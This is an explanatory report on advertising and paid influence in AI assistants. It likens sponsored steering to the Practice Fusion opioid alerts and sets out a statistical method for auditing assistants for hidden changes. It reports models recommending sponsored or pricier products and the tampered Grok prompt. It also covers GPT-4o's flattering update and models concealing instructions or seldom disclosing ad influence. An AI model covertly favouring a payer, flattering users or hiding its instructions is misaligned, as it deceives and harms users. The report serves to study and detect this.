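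Under the version of November 20, 2026, OpenAI approves health and finance advertisers in the United States case by case. The finance list includes credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and brokerages. The health list includes supplements, medical tests, health insurance and hospitals, but not prescription drugs. A question about the price of home cholesterol tests could therefore carry an ad. OpenAI still excludes ads from conversations that reveal serious financial hardship and from those about a sensitive health condition that affects the user or someone close to them, which should include a conversation about a parent's stroke.

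Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that the February launch announcement still contained the older, stricter promise in August. The article also reports a count by SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, which found ads on 28.69% of commercial prompts in its healthcare category. A reader who relied on the announcement would therefore have the wrong idea of where ads appear. The count is not evidence that OpenAI broke its placement rules, because the prompts were shopping queries rather than personal conversations about illness.

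The health list includes "disease awareness campaigns". A company that dominates the treatment of a condition could buy such an ad for the same reason Purdue paid for unbranded alerts. Unlike doctors using Practice Fusion, the user would at least see a labelled ad under the answer.

### OpenEvidence and drug advertising

OpenEvidence is the closest current parallel to Practice Fusion's business. It is an AI search service that answers doctors' clinical questions from medical journals. Investors recently valued it at $15 billion, according to *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026). Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites an NBC News figure that about 65% of American doctors used it in April 2026. Doctors pay nothing, and drug advertising covers part of the cost.

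In an advertising policy dated August 2024, OpenEvidence promises an "impenetrable separation" between ads and information. It describes the two systems as fully unconnected and labels its ads. But it accepts "native advertisements", which are ads designed to match the material around them, and an ad may lead to sponsored content on OpenEvidence's own platform. The company can change the policy at any time by posting a new one.

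A busy doctor could mistake a native ad for the service's own information more easily than they could a banner, so to answer the question about neutral appearance, we have to inspect the screen as well as the policy. None of this suggests that drug makers influence the answers.

Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion over a sponsored alert, not its ordinary advertising. An auditor of a clinical assistant should therefore ask the company that makes it for a list of everything it sells to drug makers, including research partnerships and sponsored features.

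### Shopping commissions and other assistants

Assistants can now complete purchases as well as suggest them. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agent, called a "dot", pay for things such as a sweater or a hotel room. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user first reviews the merchant, items, total and card. Those details would not show whether the merchant had paid a commission.

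Commissions are common in online retail, and whether one distorts an assistant's advice depends largely on how the rates vary. If two similar hotels each charge $200 a night and pay the deployer a 5% commission, the deployer earns $10 a night whichever one the user books. If one hotel raises its commission to 15%, the deployer earns $30 a night from it, $20 more than from the other, and has a reason to list it first. Even with a uniform percentage, the deployer has a reason to favour expensive rooms, since 5% of $400 is $20. The most useful question for an auditor is whether the ranking system receives the commission rate, or anything derived from it, as an input.

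Google also places ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. KampaignLab reports ads on 29.45% of commercial queries there, compared with 25.94% for ChatGPT. These figures show that companies are paying, but not how easily users can tell an ad from the answer or whether the payment affects the answer. The same is true of sponsored results in any other assistant.

The table applies the six questions to the Pain CDS and four of these arrangements. The entries for ads in ChatGPT and OpenEvidence rely on the companies' own accounts.

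| Question | Pain CDS | Shop's assistant selling its own goods | Ads in ChatGPT | Ads in OpenEvidence | Commission on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a third party pay? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, including drug makers | Yes, the seller |
| Was the purpose to move choices its way? | Yes | Yes, towards the shop | Yes | Yes | Likely where a seller pays a higher rate |
| Did the payer shape the content? | Yes, the alerts and the menu | No outside payer | The ad only | The ad only | Only if the commission affects the ranking |
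| Did the result look neutral? | Yes | No | No, the ads carry labels | No, but native ads may blur the line | Yes, unless the user learns of the commission |
| Did it depart from a standard? | Yes, the CDC guideline and the label | Not usually | Not in the answer | Not in the answer | If a worse or dearer option moves up |
| Did success mean sales? | Yes, extra prescriptions | Yes | Yes, clicks and return on ad spend | Not stated in its policy | Yes |

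Ads in ChatGPT resemble the Pain CDS in payment, purpose and the use of sales to measure success. If OpenAI's separation works as described, they differ from it in the two most important respects. A commission that varies between sellers and affects the ranking would be much closer to the opioid alerts, even if advertisers wrote none of the text.

### What developers allow

OpenAI's rules are strictest for its own product. It instructs its models not to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In its example, a user with little money asks whether to upgrade from the free plan, and the approved answer is that the free plan may well be enough. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) also commits the company never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and a secret instruction to favour an advertiser would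 break that commitment.

Deployers that build their own assistants on OpenAI's models (OpenAI calls them "developers") have far more freedom. OpenAI encourages but does not require them to follow the principles it sets for ChatGPT. Objectivity is a default that a deployer can override. In one example, a deployer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply argues that side. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

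The honesty rules have a similar exception. The model must not covertly pursue goals that influence its answers unless it is explicitly instructed to, and a deployer can give that instruction. OpenAI's example is a bot called Fred, whose deployer doesn't want users to know which model it runs on. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. By the same reasoning, a deployer could apparently tell an assistant to favour a hotel chain and not mention the payment, and the model would be expected to comply. The rule against having an agenda would not prevent this, because it covers only the assistant's own agenda.

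OpenAI's remaining protection is its usage policies, under which a deployer can lose its account for some forms of intentional deception. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* described a firmer rule in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, that deployers may not feign neutrality while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI can enforce either rule only if it discovers the violation. The quotations and examples above come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes described in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers and the handling of false premises, with no mention of advertising.

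OpenAI justifies this latitude by arguing that deployers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive in an open market. That is plausible for restrictions that people can see. If an assistant will discuss only recipes, its users will notice and can go elsewhere. But users can't react to a silent change. Practice Fusion's doctors almost never switched systems, so there may be little market pressure even over several years.

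Anthropic has ruled out advertising in its own assistant, Claude. Its February 2026 announcement, *Claude is a space to think*, promises no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on Claude's responses and no product placements that users did not ask for. Claude may still help people shop, but the user has to start the transaction. Anthropic bases this policy partly on Claude's constitution, the document that guides its training, which makes being genuinely helpful a core principle. The announcement does not set terms for other companies that build assistants on Claude, so it gives no assurance about an assistant run by a travel site or a pharmacy.

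### The dispute over ad-funded assistants

The main argument for advertising is that it gives more people access to AI assistants. Running an assistant for more than a billion people a week is expensive, and OpenAI presents ads as one way to keep a free version available to them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads "a last resort" in May 2024. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI's Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* reports that by January 2026 he was defending them on the grounds that many people want to use a lot of AI without paying. OpenEvidence makes the same argument for medicine, saying that advertising lets a doctor in a small practice use the same service as one in a wealthy hospital.

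Supporters also cite separation and choice. OpenAI lets free-plan users turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. It also argues that a relevant ad can be useful to someone already comparing products. That is surely true in some cases, but Search Engine Journal reports that SE Ranking found 14.35% of ad appearances were no more closely related to their own prompt than to a randomly chosen one.

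Anthropic opposes ads in assistants because people reveal more in an open conversation than in a search box, often about private matters. Its example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertising would also consider whether it could sell the user something. If ads influenced the answer, the user could not easily tell whether a suggestion was meant to help them or to make a sale.

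This argument applies mainly to ads that influence responses, and OpenAI says its ads do not. Anthropic also objects to ads that only appear alongside responses, because they reward the company for keeping people in conversation longer, when the most useful exchange might be a short one. OpenAI replies that it does not optimise for time spent. Anthropic also expects advertising to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on it, blurring boundaries that were once clear.

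The record since February 2026 supports part of that prediction. In ten months, OpenAI opened medical, legal and financial conversations to ads, admitted new categories of advertiser and tested a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. But OpenAI's published terms have not changed the boundary between ads and answers, which matters most for comparison with Practice Fusion. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about labelled ads, which users can see and judge, but it would be poor evidence about hidden influence, since people don't lose trust over something they haven't noticed.

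Critics of advertising in medical tools can point to an older norm from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which advises journals against selling ads meant to appear beside editorial content about the same product. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* cites this norm and argues that some AI tools for clinicians now sell ads this way. Because the norm concerns placement, it would count against an ad for a heart drug beside an answer about that drug even if the advertiser had no influence on the answer.

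Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI and OpenEvidence earn money from the ads they defend. Anthropic sells subscriptions and business contracts, and EBSCO sells a subscription service that competes with OpenEvidence. Anthropic concedes that its choice not to run ads has tradeoffs, that opt-in or more transparent advertising might avoid some of its concerns, and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defends paid influence over its own assistant's answers. They disagree about whether a company that depends on advertising can keep that influence out for long.

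### No documented case of secret tuning

A limited search in late 2026 found no documented case of a deployer secretly tuning an assistant's answers for a paying partner. It did find warnings, such as The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026), and experiments on sponsored answers, reported in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026). In these experiments, the researchers arranged the sponsorship themselves.

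That absence is only weak evidence that nobody is doing it. In the opioid case, the sponsor's role became public only through a criminal investigation with access to internal emails. A sentence in a system prompt would be harder to spot than an alert, because each user would see one ordinary-looking answer and have nothing to compare it with.

Proving that a payment changed an assistant's answers would take both documents and evidence from the answers themselves. A contract or an email could show that a partner paid for influence, but not that the answers changed. Answers that consistently favour one company could also result from brand familiarity or sponsored reviews, without any payment to the deployer. Prosecutors in the opioid case could demand the companies' documents, but most people who suspect a paid change to an AI assistant will have to start with its answers.

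## Testing an assistant for a hidden change

### How the opioid scheme came to light

Tens of thousands of clinicians could read the opioid alerts and open the treatment menu, but nothing on the screen showed why the alerts existed.

Prosecutors learned the purpose from documents, which Practice Fusion was slow to hand over. According to the US Department of Justice, the company repeatedly tried to limit what it produced under subpoena while assuring the government that it had found nothing troubling. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company in writing that they did not consider it cooperative, and soon afterwards they began conducting part of the investigation covertly. Practice Fusion carried out another internal investigation and produced more evidence only after prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges. The department says the case was the first criminal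 action against an EHR vendor.

The proof came from internal emails. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Practice Fusion employee wrote after a call in May 2016, two months before the alerts went live, that he kept hearing Purdue "revert back to 'Rx lift' as the primary objective of the program". "Rx lift" means more prescriptions. A doctor could have clicked through every alert without discovering that objective.

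Someone testing an AI assistant from outside is in much the same position as those doctors, but can ask the same question thousands of times and count the answers. This can show whether the assistant's behaviour changed, roughly when, and who gained from it.

### The test, step by step

An auditor who suspects a travel assistant of favouring one hotel chain starts by choosing a fixed set of questions, which should resemble the ones people ask. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) audited product advice from ChatGPT and Google in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 questions, typically about eight words long, from public collections of chatbot conversations and kept the users' spelling.

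The wording of an auditor's questions can decide the result. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models and found that a short addition to the user's prompt removed the effect in every model. An auditor who asks for neat comparison tables could therefore get fair answers from an assistant that steers other users. The questions also have to relate to what the sponsor sells, because questions about visas would not expose a bias towards a hotel chain. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers built a chatbot that worked products into its replies, and they instructed it to do so only when the products were relevant.

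Next, the auditor records a baseline by running the whole set several times and saving the full answers with the date and a screenshot. The auditor then repeats the set after each announced update, and also at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes. If the deal began before the baseline, comparing answers over time won't reveal it, and the auditor has to rely on other comparisons.

One test is to swap brand names. The auditor describes two hotels and asks which is better, then exchanges their names while keeping the prices and locations the same. If the recommendation follows the name, the assistant favours that name. The auditor should also vary the order of the hotels, because *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, cites evidence that product names and document order both distort rankings. Sales talk can distort recommendations too. When *Is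 Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested phrases such as "Sold 50k+ units", the models' accuracy fell by 18.5% to 24.5%.

Those preferences can all arise without a payment to the deployer, so a single swap test can't distinguish a sponsored hotel from a famous one. Repeating the test helps, because a preference that comes from fame was probably already present at the baseline, and one bought last month wasn't.

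The auditor should also compare the deployer's product with the same model without the deployer's additions. A travel site that rents its model adds its own system prompt, but an auditor can usually use the model without that prompt through the developer's API, the connection that other companies' software uses. If only the site's version favours the chain, something the site added is probably the cause. This comparison can't detect a preference that the developer trained into the model, because both versions would share it.

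A product can differ greatly from its API even without a hidden change. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after capturing the answer on the consumer website. For ChatGPT, the two versions shared on average only 12.0% of the source sites they displayed, and in 60.9% of pairs they shared none. The figure for Google's Gemini was 14.8%. The team could not tell how much of this came from different models or settings. A gap between the product and the API on one day is therefore weak evidence of a hidden instruction, though one that appears suddenly is better evidence.

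Finally, raters score the answers without knowing which condition produced them, because someone who expects the June answers to be biased may read a neutral sentence as a sales pitch. A language model can do most of the scoring once people have checked it against their own judgements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured agreement between the model and people on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.88 for listing the recommended products, but only 0.08 for deciding whether an answer was an unranked list. Counting which hotels appear is more reliable than judging how warmly the assistant describes them.

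### Classes of product and missing warnings

The Pain CDS named no brand, so a count of brand mentions would have missed it. Raters therefore need to record the class of product as well as the brand. For a question about pain, they might note whether the answer suggests an extended-release opioid, an immediate-release opioid, another painkiller, physical therapy or no treatment. They could then see a rise in extended-release opioids from, say, 4% of answers to 8%, even if no answer named a brand. The classes to watch are those in which one company has most of the sales, which for the travel assistant might include airport hotels if a single chain owns most of them.

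The questions should also cover people who ought to get different advice. One could describe a patient with severe, continuous pain who already takes opioids every day, and another could describe a patient with a twisted knee who has never taken any. An increase in opioid suggestions for the knee patient would be more worrying, because the Pain CDS departed furthest from the guideline for patients like that. Some questions should not ask for a product, since an assistant can also bring one up unprompted, as an alert does.

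Missing warnings are harder to notice than extra suggestions, so the auditor should decide in advance which warnings a good answer needs. For an extended-release opioid, the list could include the higher risk of overdose and the advice to try immediate-release drugs first. Raters count how many of these warnings each answer contains. If the assistant mentioned overdose in 90% of answers in March and 60% in June, it has become more favourable to the drug, even if it recommends the drug no more often.

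*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test that scored whether chatbots warned shoppers about risky sites. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Among the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Podqi was looking at scams, but the same scoring would work for a sponsor's product.

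### How many answers the test needs

An assistant's answers to the same question vary, so the auditor needs enough answers to tell a real change from chance. The usual design is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. A two-sided test can detect a fall as well as a rise. The 5% is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 80% is the chance of detecting a real change of the size the auditor cares about.

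Let p₁ be the share of answers that recommend the chain before the change, and p₂ the share afterwards. The number of answers needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%. For a rise from 20% to 25%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 answers before the change and 1,100 after it. Detecting a smaller change takes far more answers, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

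| Recommendations rise from 20% to | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 30% | 290 |
| 25% | 1,100 |
| 22% | 6,500 |
| 21% | 25,600 |

A rise of one percentage point could still be worth paying for. On a service that answers a million hotel questions a month, it would give the chain 10,000 extra recommendations. A deployer could sell a change that is valuable to the partner but too small for most outside audits to detect.

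The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. An auditor who asks 110 questions ten times each gets 1,100 answers, but learns more from them about those 110 questions than about hotel questions in general. To support a broader claim, the auditor needs many different questions and should compare the results question by question.

Testing many companies at once also makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor checks 20 hotel chains at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed for any of them, the tests will still produce one false alarm on average. To guard against this, the auditor can use one batch of answers to find a suspect, then collect a fresh batch to test only that chain.

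### Chance, personalisation and updates

Two screenshots with different hotels are no evidence of a deal, because these systems' answers vary a lot at random. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each question three times and measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of recommended products they shared by the number of different products across both. Two answers that each name three products, one of them shared, would score 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. ChatGPT averaged 0.178, Gemini 0.287, and AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, 0.421. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the team counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

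Collecting more answers reduces the effect of chance, but personalisation can bias a test of any size. If the auditor collects the baseline from a new account and the later answers from an account that has discussed luxury travel for six months, the account's history could explain the whole difference. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues avoided this on the two chatbot websites by using a fresh, logged-out browser each time and always connecting from the Netherlands.

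That makes the comparison fair, but it would miss a change aimed only at certain users. Someone who tested Practice Fusion's software using only imaginary patients without pain would not have reached the treatment menu. An auditor could look for targeted changes by creating accounts with different histories. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on a study of ChatGPT's advertising that used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. The auditor could ask the hotel questions from similar accounts, provided each group had enough answers to analyze separately.

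Ordinary updates are the most likely innocent explanation for a lasting shift. By May 2025, the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had been through five major updates since its launch, according to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of OpenAI's account (Willison, 2025). Any of them could have changed which hotels it recommended.

The direct connection to the model also helps here. Suppose recommendations for the chain rise from 20% to 27% on the travel site, but only from 20% to 25% when the same model is reached directly. The update probably explains five points of the site's rise, which leaves two for the site to account for. To detect a change of the same size, this calculation needs about twice as many answers in each of its four groups as a simple before-and-after test needs in each of its two. It also works only if the site and the API switch to the new model at about the same time.

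### What recent audits have found

The most thorough paired test so far is a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, reported in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026). Researchers gave 12 models the same 33 clinical cases, with or without a real, labelled drug advertisement placed just before the case. Across 258,559 answers, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the rate rose from 0% to 100%.

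The shift was often between treatments that were all clinically appropriate, and the ads did not clearly increase recommendations of plainly inferior drugs. A reviewer who checked only for medical errors could have passed nearly all the answers. The study shows how easily an ad can sway a model that reads it, but not that ads sway ChatGPT's answers in practice, because OpenAI says that by default the model can't see the ad below its answer.

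Wu and colleagues tested how models handle a conflict between the user's interests and the company's. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. In 94%, GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options. Newer models have replaced both. The results suggest that a deployer would not have needed much technical skill to get this behaviour.

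Testers can also make mistakes without noticing, and *Just Ask for a Table* identified three that could affect such an experiment. A sensible check is to build a small assistant, secretly tell it to favour one hotel chain, and see whether the test catches it. If it doesn't, a clean result for the real assistant means very little.

Some servers that give AI models access to outside tools place ads in the results the models read. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured these ads, which were already in use rather than written by researchers. The researchers confirmed 101,363 server addresses. An auditor who found nothing wrong in a deployer's system prompt would still have to check what the tools return.

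### Grok and GPT-4o in 2025

Outsiders have noticed system-wide changes without any formal test. For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users discovered the fault because the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

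Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process. xAI had blamed another unauthorised change for an incident that February. This time it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, and The Decoder (2025) confirms that they went online. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare versions, but it would not reveal a change made through training or search.

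The GPT-4o incident came from an ordinary update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model had become too agreeable and even endorsed delusions.

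No one has reported a payment in either incident, and both were much easier to notice than a sponsored recommendation would be. A single Grok answer about South Africa to an unrelated question was obviously wrong. If a travel assistant recommended one chain in 25% of its answers instead of 20%, only about one answer in 20 would change, and each would look normal. Users noticed only the behaviour in both incidents; the explanations came from the companies, and xAI did not name the person responsible.

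### Asking the assistant

An auditor can ask the assistant whether it has instructions to favour anyone, but there is little evidence on how often a model would disclose them. Shryock reports that in part of the Mount Sinai study, models mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of their written answers, although they repeated its claims more often. This suggests that models seldom disclose the influence unprompted, but a direct question might lead them to do so more often. A deployer can also tell the model to keep its instructions secret, and OpenAI's published rules allow some secrecy of this kind.

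Models can also give false or unverifiable answers about themselves. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the logged-out version of ChatGPT which model it was, it named a model, but they could not check the answer. But in May 2025, Grok told users that its instructions required it to treat "white genocide" as real, which broadly fits xAI's later account of the change.

An admission is therefore worth following up, especially if the assistant repeats the same wording in several new conversations. A denial is almost no evidence, because an assistant told to conceal a hidden instruction would give the same reply as one that had no such instruction.

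### Payment and intent

Suppose every part of the test succeeds, and the travel assistant has clearly favoured one chain since June 3. The chain might have paid for that or supplied better data about its rooms, or the deployer might honestly have decided that its hotels were good. All three explanations could produce the same answers, so the auditor needs records to tell which is true.

| What the auditor wants to know | Records that can show it |
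|---|---|
| What changed, and when | Dated versions of the system prompt, search rankings, tool settings and training examples |
| Whether anyone paid | Contracts, invoices, commission rates, discounts and side letters |
| What the payer controlled | Drafts with comments, and emails approving or requesting edits |
| Why the companies did it | Sales forecasts, internal messages, meeting notes and staff bonuses |
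| How they judged the result | Reports sent to the partner, and the figures in them |

Test results make these records easier to search. If tests show that the shift began on June 3, an auditor can look for a prompt edit that week and a contract in the months before.

Reading only the contract may mislead an auditor. Practice Fusion's contract showed the payment but not its purpose, which appeared in emails, the sales model and Purdue's marketing plans. An auditor should therefore ask the partner for its records too.

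Prosecutors can subpoena the files, and a deployer's own counsel can ask colleagues for them. Outside researchers usually can do neither, but their position has improved somewhat in the European Union. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which requires independent audits and data access for researchers, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. Researchers will probably learn more from that data about what ChatGPT recommends than about any private deal behind a recommendation.

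## Estimating how far a changed default moves decisions

Records can prove that a partner paid for a change and wanted more sales, but not that anyone decided differently because of it. A regulator setting a penalty, or a lawyer assessing a deployer's liability, also needs an estimate of how much the change affected decisions. The best-known estimate for the opioid alerts is weaker than it looks.

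### What Practice Fusion admitted

Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate. The U.S. Department of Justice placed this admission under a heading which states that the alerts "resulted in additional prescriptions", but the text below it does not give the two rates or the number of prescriptions.

In the agreement that put the prosecution on hold, the US Department of Justice wrote that the alerts had caused "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions" for extended-release opioids, and that federal programmes such as Medicare had paid for a substantial portion of them. But Practice Fusion agreed to admit this only if prosecutors decided that it had broken the agreement and failed to fix the breach. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the company confessed to causing those prescriptions.

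Prosecutors based the statement on the higher rate among clinicians who received the alerts, but that comparison can't establish cause. Patients' pain set off the later alerts, so clinicians who treated a lot of pain received more of them. Suppose a pain clinic writes 40 prescriptions for extended-release opioids a year and a skin clinic writes one, and both ignore every alert. The pain clinic will still receive far more alerts and write 39 more prescriptions, even though the alerts caused none of the difference.

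Practice Fusion could have measured the alerts' effect on prescribing by switching them on for a randomly chosen half of its clinics. Random assignment would have spread the pain specialists across both halves, so any later gap in prescribing would probably have come from the alerts. *Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder* reports a similar trial, which randomly assigned whole groups of patients to usual care or to a tool that helps doctors treat opioid addiction. Among 10,891 patients, doctors ordered addiction medication or a referral for 14.0% with the tool and 9.4% without it. The trial found no difference in overdoses or deaths while it ran, so a change in what doctors order may have no measurable effect on patients.

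### One extra prescription in thousands of alerts

"Tens of thousands" of extra prescriptions could mean anything from about 20,000 to about 90,000. The alerts went off about 230 million times, so that range works out to between one extra prescription per 11,500 alerts and roughly one per 2,600.

No clinician could have noticed an effect of that size. The alerts had reached 97,000 clinicians by November 2016. If the extra prescriptions were spread evenly among them, 20,000 would be one for every five clinicians in almost three years, and 90,000 would be just under one each. The average clinician would have seen about 2,400 alerts in that time. A doctor who wrote one more opioid prescription for a patient in pain would have had no reason to connect it with the software.

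Purdue could still have profited. It paid $959,700, or $11 to $48 per extra prescription on these figures. The average prescription for a long-acting opioid, the category that includes extended-release drugs, cost about $194 in the Medicare data that Li and Zhou used. Some of the extra money went to other manufacturers, but Purdue did not need all of it to recover what it had paid.

The rate per alert makes doctors look more resistant than they were. Many alerts must have appeared for patients whom nobody would have considered for an opioid, and those alerts had no prescription to change. A rate per relevant decision would be more informative, but the court papers don't provide one.

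### What happened to prescribing over time

Li and Zhou provide the best evidence that the alerts themselves changed prescribing. They followed 57,138 doctors through Medicare's yearly prescription records from 2013 to 2021. Of these, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion's EHR before the alerts existed. The rest worked in the same areas and specialties but used other systems.

Li and Zhou used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's prescribing changed rather than how much each group prescribed. Between 2013–15 and 2016–18, the comparison doctors' average fell by 3.6 long-acting opioid prescriptions a year, from 17.5 to 13.9. The average for Practice Fusion's doctors fell by 2.5, from 16.2 to 13.7. If their prescribing had fallen as much as the comparison group's, they would each have written about 1.1 fewer prescriptions a year. After adjusting for differences in patients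 and location, Li and Zhou estimated the gap at about 0.8 prescriptions a year, or 5.9%.

The alerts therefore seem to have slowed a decline rather than started a rise. Even while the alerts were running, Practice Fusion's doctors wrote slightly fewer of these prescriptions than the comparison doctors, an average of 13.7 against 13.9. Comparing only these averages would have made the alerts look harmless.

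Several checks support the estimate. Practice Fusion's doctors did not prescribe significantly more short-acting opioids, antibiotics or antipsychotics, so they were not simply prescribing more of everything. The increase came mainly from more patients receiving long-acting opioids, not from larger supplies for each patient. It was greatest, at about 18%, among doctors who had written no prescriptions for long-acting opioids in 2015, and it disappeared among those who had written around three.

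Li and Zhou also found that the gap grew after Practice Fusion removed the alerts. From 2019 to 2021 its doctors wrote 11.6% more long-acting prescriptions than the comparison trend would predict. The gap lasted too long to be explained by the alerts still running in the first months of 2019. Li and Zhou attribute it to habit. In their model, changed habits already accounted for 54% of the effect while the alerts were on. The journal version, *The Impact of Manipulated Clinical Decision Support Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, gives the same figure. Doctors who moved to another city or changed their main affiliation after 2019 still prescribed more, which counts against the explanation that addicted patients kept returning to the same doctors.

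The growing gap calls for more caution than the rest of the study, because it could reflect either a prescribing habit or some other difference between Practice Fusion's customers and their neighbours that widened over the same years. Li and Zhou tested how much unrelated drift between the groups it would take to undermine their result. The average effect from 2017 to 2021 remained statistically significant at the 5% level if the groups had drifted apart by up to three-quarters of the largest yearly drift seen before the alerts. With drift as large as that earlier maximum, the effect was significant only at the 10% level. They had only three years before the alerts from which to judge the trend.

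Li and Zhou's estimate of the extra cost to Medicare, about $2 million a year, is also unreliable. It is based on a 15.4% rise in spending, which comes from a logarithmic calculation that can exaggerate changes when many doctors prescribe none of the drug. For days of supply, the same calculation gave a rise of 11.4%, while a method better suited to counts gave about 5%. Li and Zhou themselves warn against reading the larger figure as a percentage.

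Still, the study makes the prosecutors' number plausible. An extra 0.8 prescriptions a year for each of 5,401 doctors comes to about 13,000 over 2016–18. Those doctors were a small fraction of the 97,000 clinicians who received the alerts, and the records cover only patients in Medicare's drug programme, most of them elderly. Scaling the estimate up to all 97,000 clinicians would be a mistake, because many of them may never prescribe opioids.

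Li and Zhou used private insurance claims to study other patients. While the alerts were running, an area with 1% more Practice Fusion doctors had 0.15% more spending on Purdue's products. The increase was larger for patients without a recent diagnosis of chronic pain than for those with one. Areas with more Practice Fusion doctors also had more Medicare patients in treatment programmes for opioid addiction in 2020 and 2021. Li and Zhou call this last result a correlation, because Medicare did not cover these programmes before 2020 and they could not check whether those areas already had more addiction.

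### Preset opioid quantities

Trials of presets can't replace a study of the alerts, but they show how much a default changes clinicians' decisions in settings where researchers can isolate its effect.

In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomised 32 primary care sites and four emergency department sites in the Bronx. Half received a preset of 10 tablets for new prescriptions of common short-acting opioids. The others kept their existing settings, which were usually 30 tablets or blank. The study covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, from six months before the change to 18 months after.

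At the sites with the new preset, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. The share also rose at the control sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, although their software did not change. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Bachhuber and colleagues attributed 7.6 percentage points to the preset, about half of the rise at the preset sites. The average prescription shrank by 2.1 tablets. Even with 10 filled in by default, nearly half of the prescriptions at the preset sites were for more than 10 tablets.

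The effect lasted, and the share of small prescriptions grew by another two percentage points after the first six months. Patients did not visit doctors or hospitals more often, and overall they were no more likely to need another opioid prescription within 30 days. In a further analysis, however, repeat prescriptions increased for patients on the more tightly controlled opioids relative to patients on other opioids.

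The rise at the control sites is a reason to be cautious about studies without such sites. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) compared prescribing at one emergency department before and after it removed a preset of 20 tablets. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied a cut in presets that a hospital had announced to its staff. Doctors were becoming more careful with opioids throughout these years, and an announcement can change prescribing by itself, so before-and-after figures from such studies may overstate the effect of silently changing the same preset.

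Bachhuber and colleagues list ten earlier studies of new or lower opioid presets, and all ten linked them to smaller prescriptions. This agreement is weaker evidence if studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. If 100 hospitals tested a preset that had no effect, about five would find a significant effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If only those five published, every published study would report an effect that doesn't exist. Researchers who pool studies of defaults from many fields tend to report large average effects, but they dispute how much would remain after correcting for publication bias. An auditor should start from a controlled trial of a similar default rather than a pooled average.

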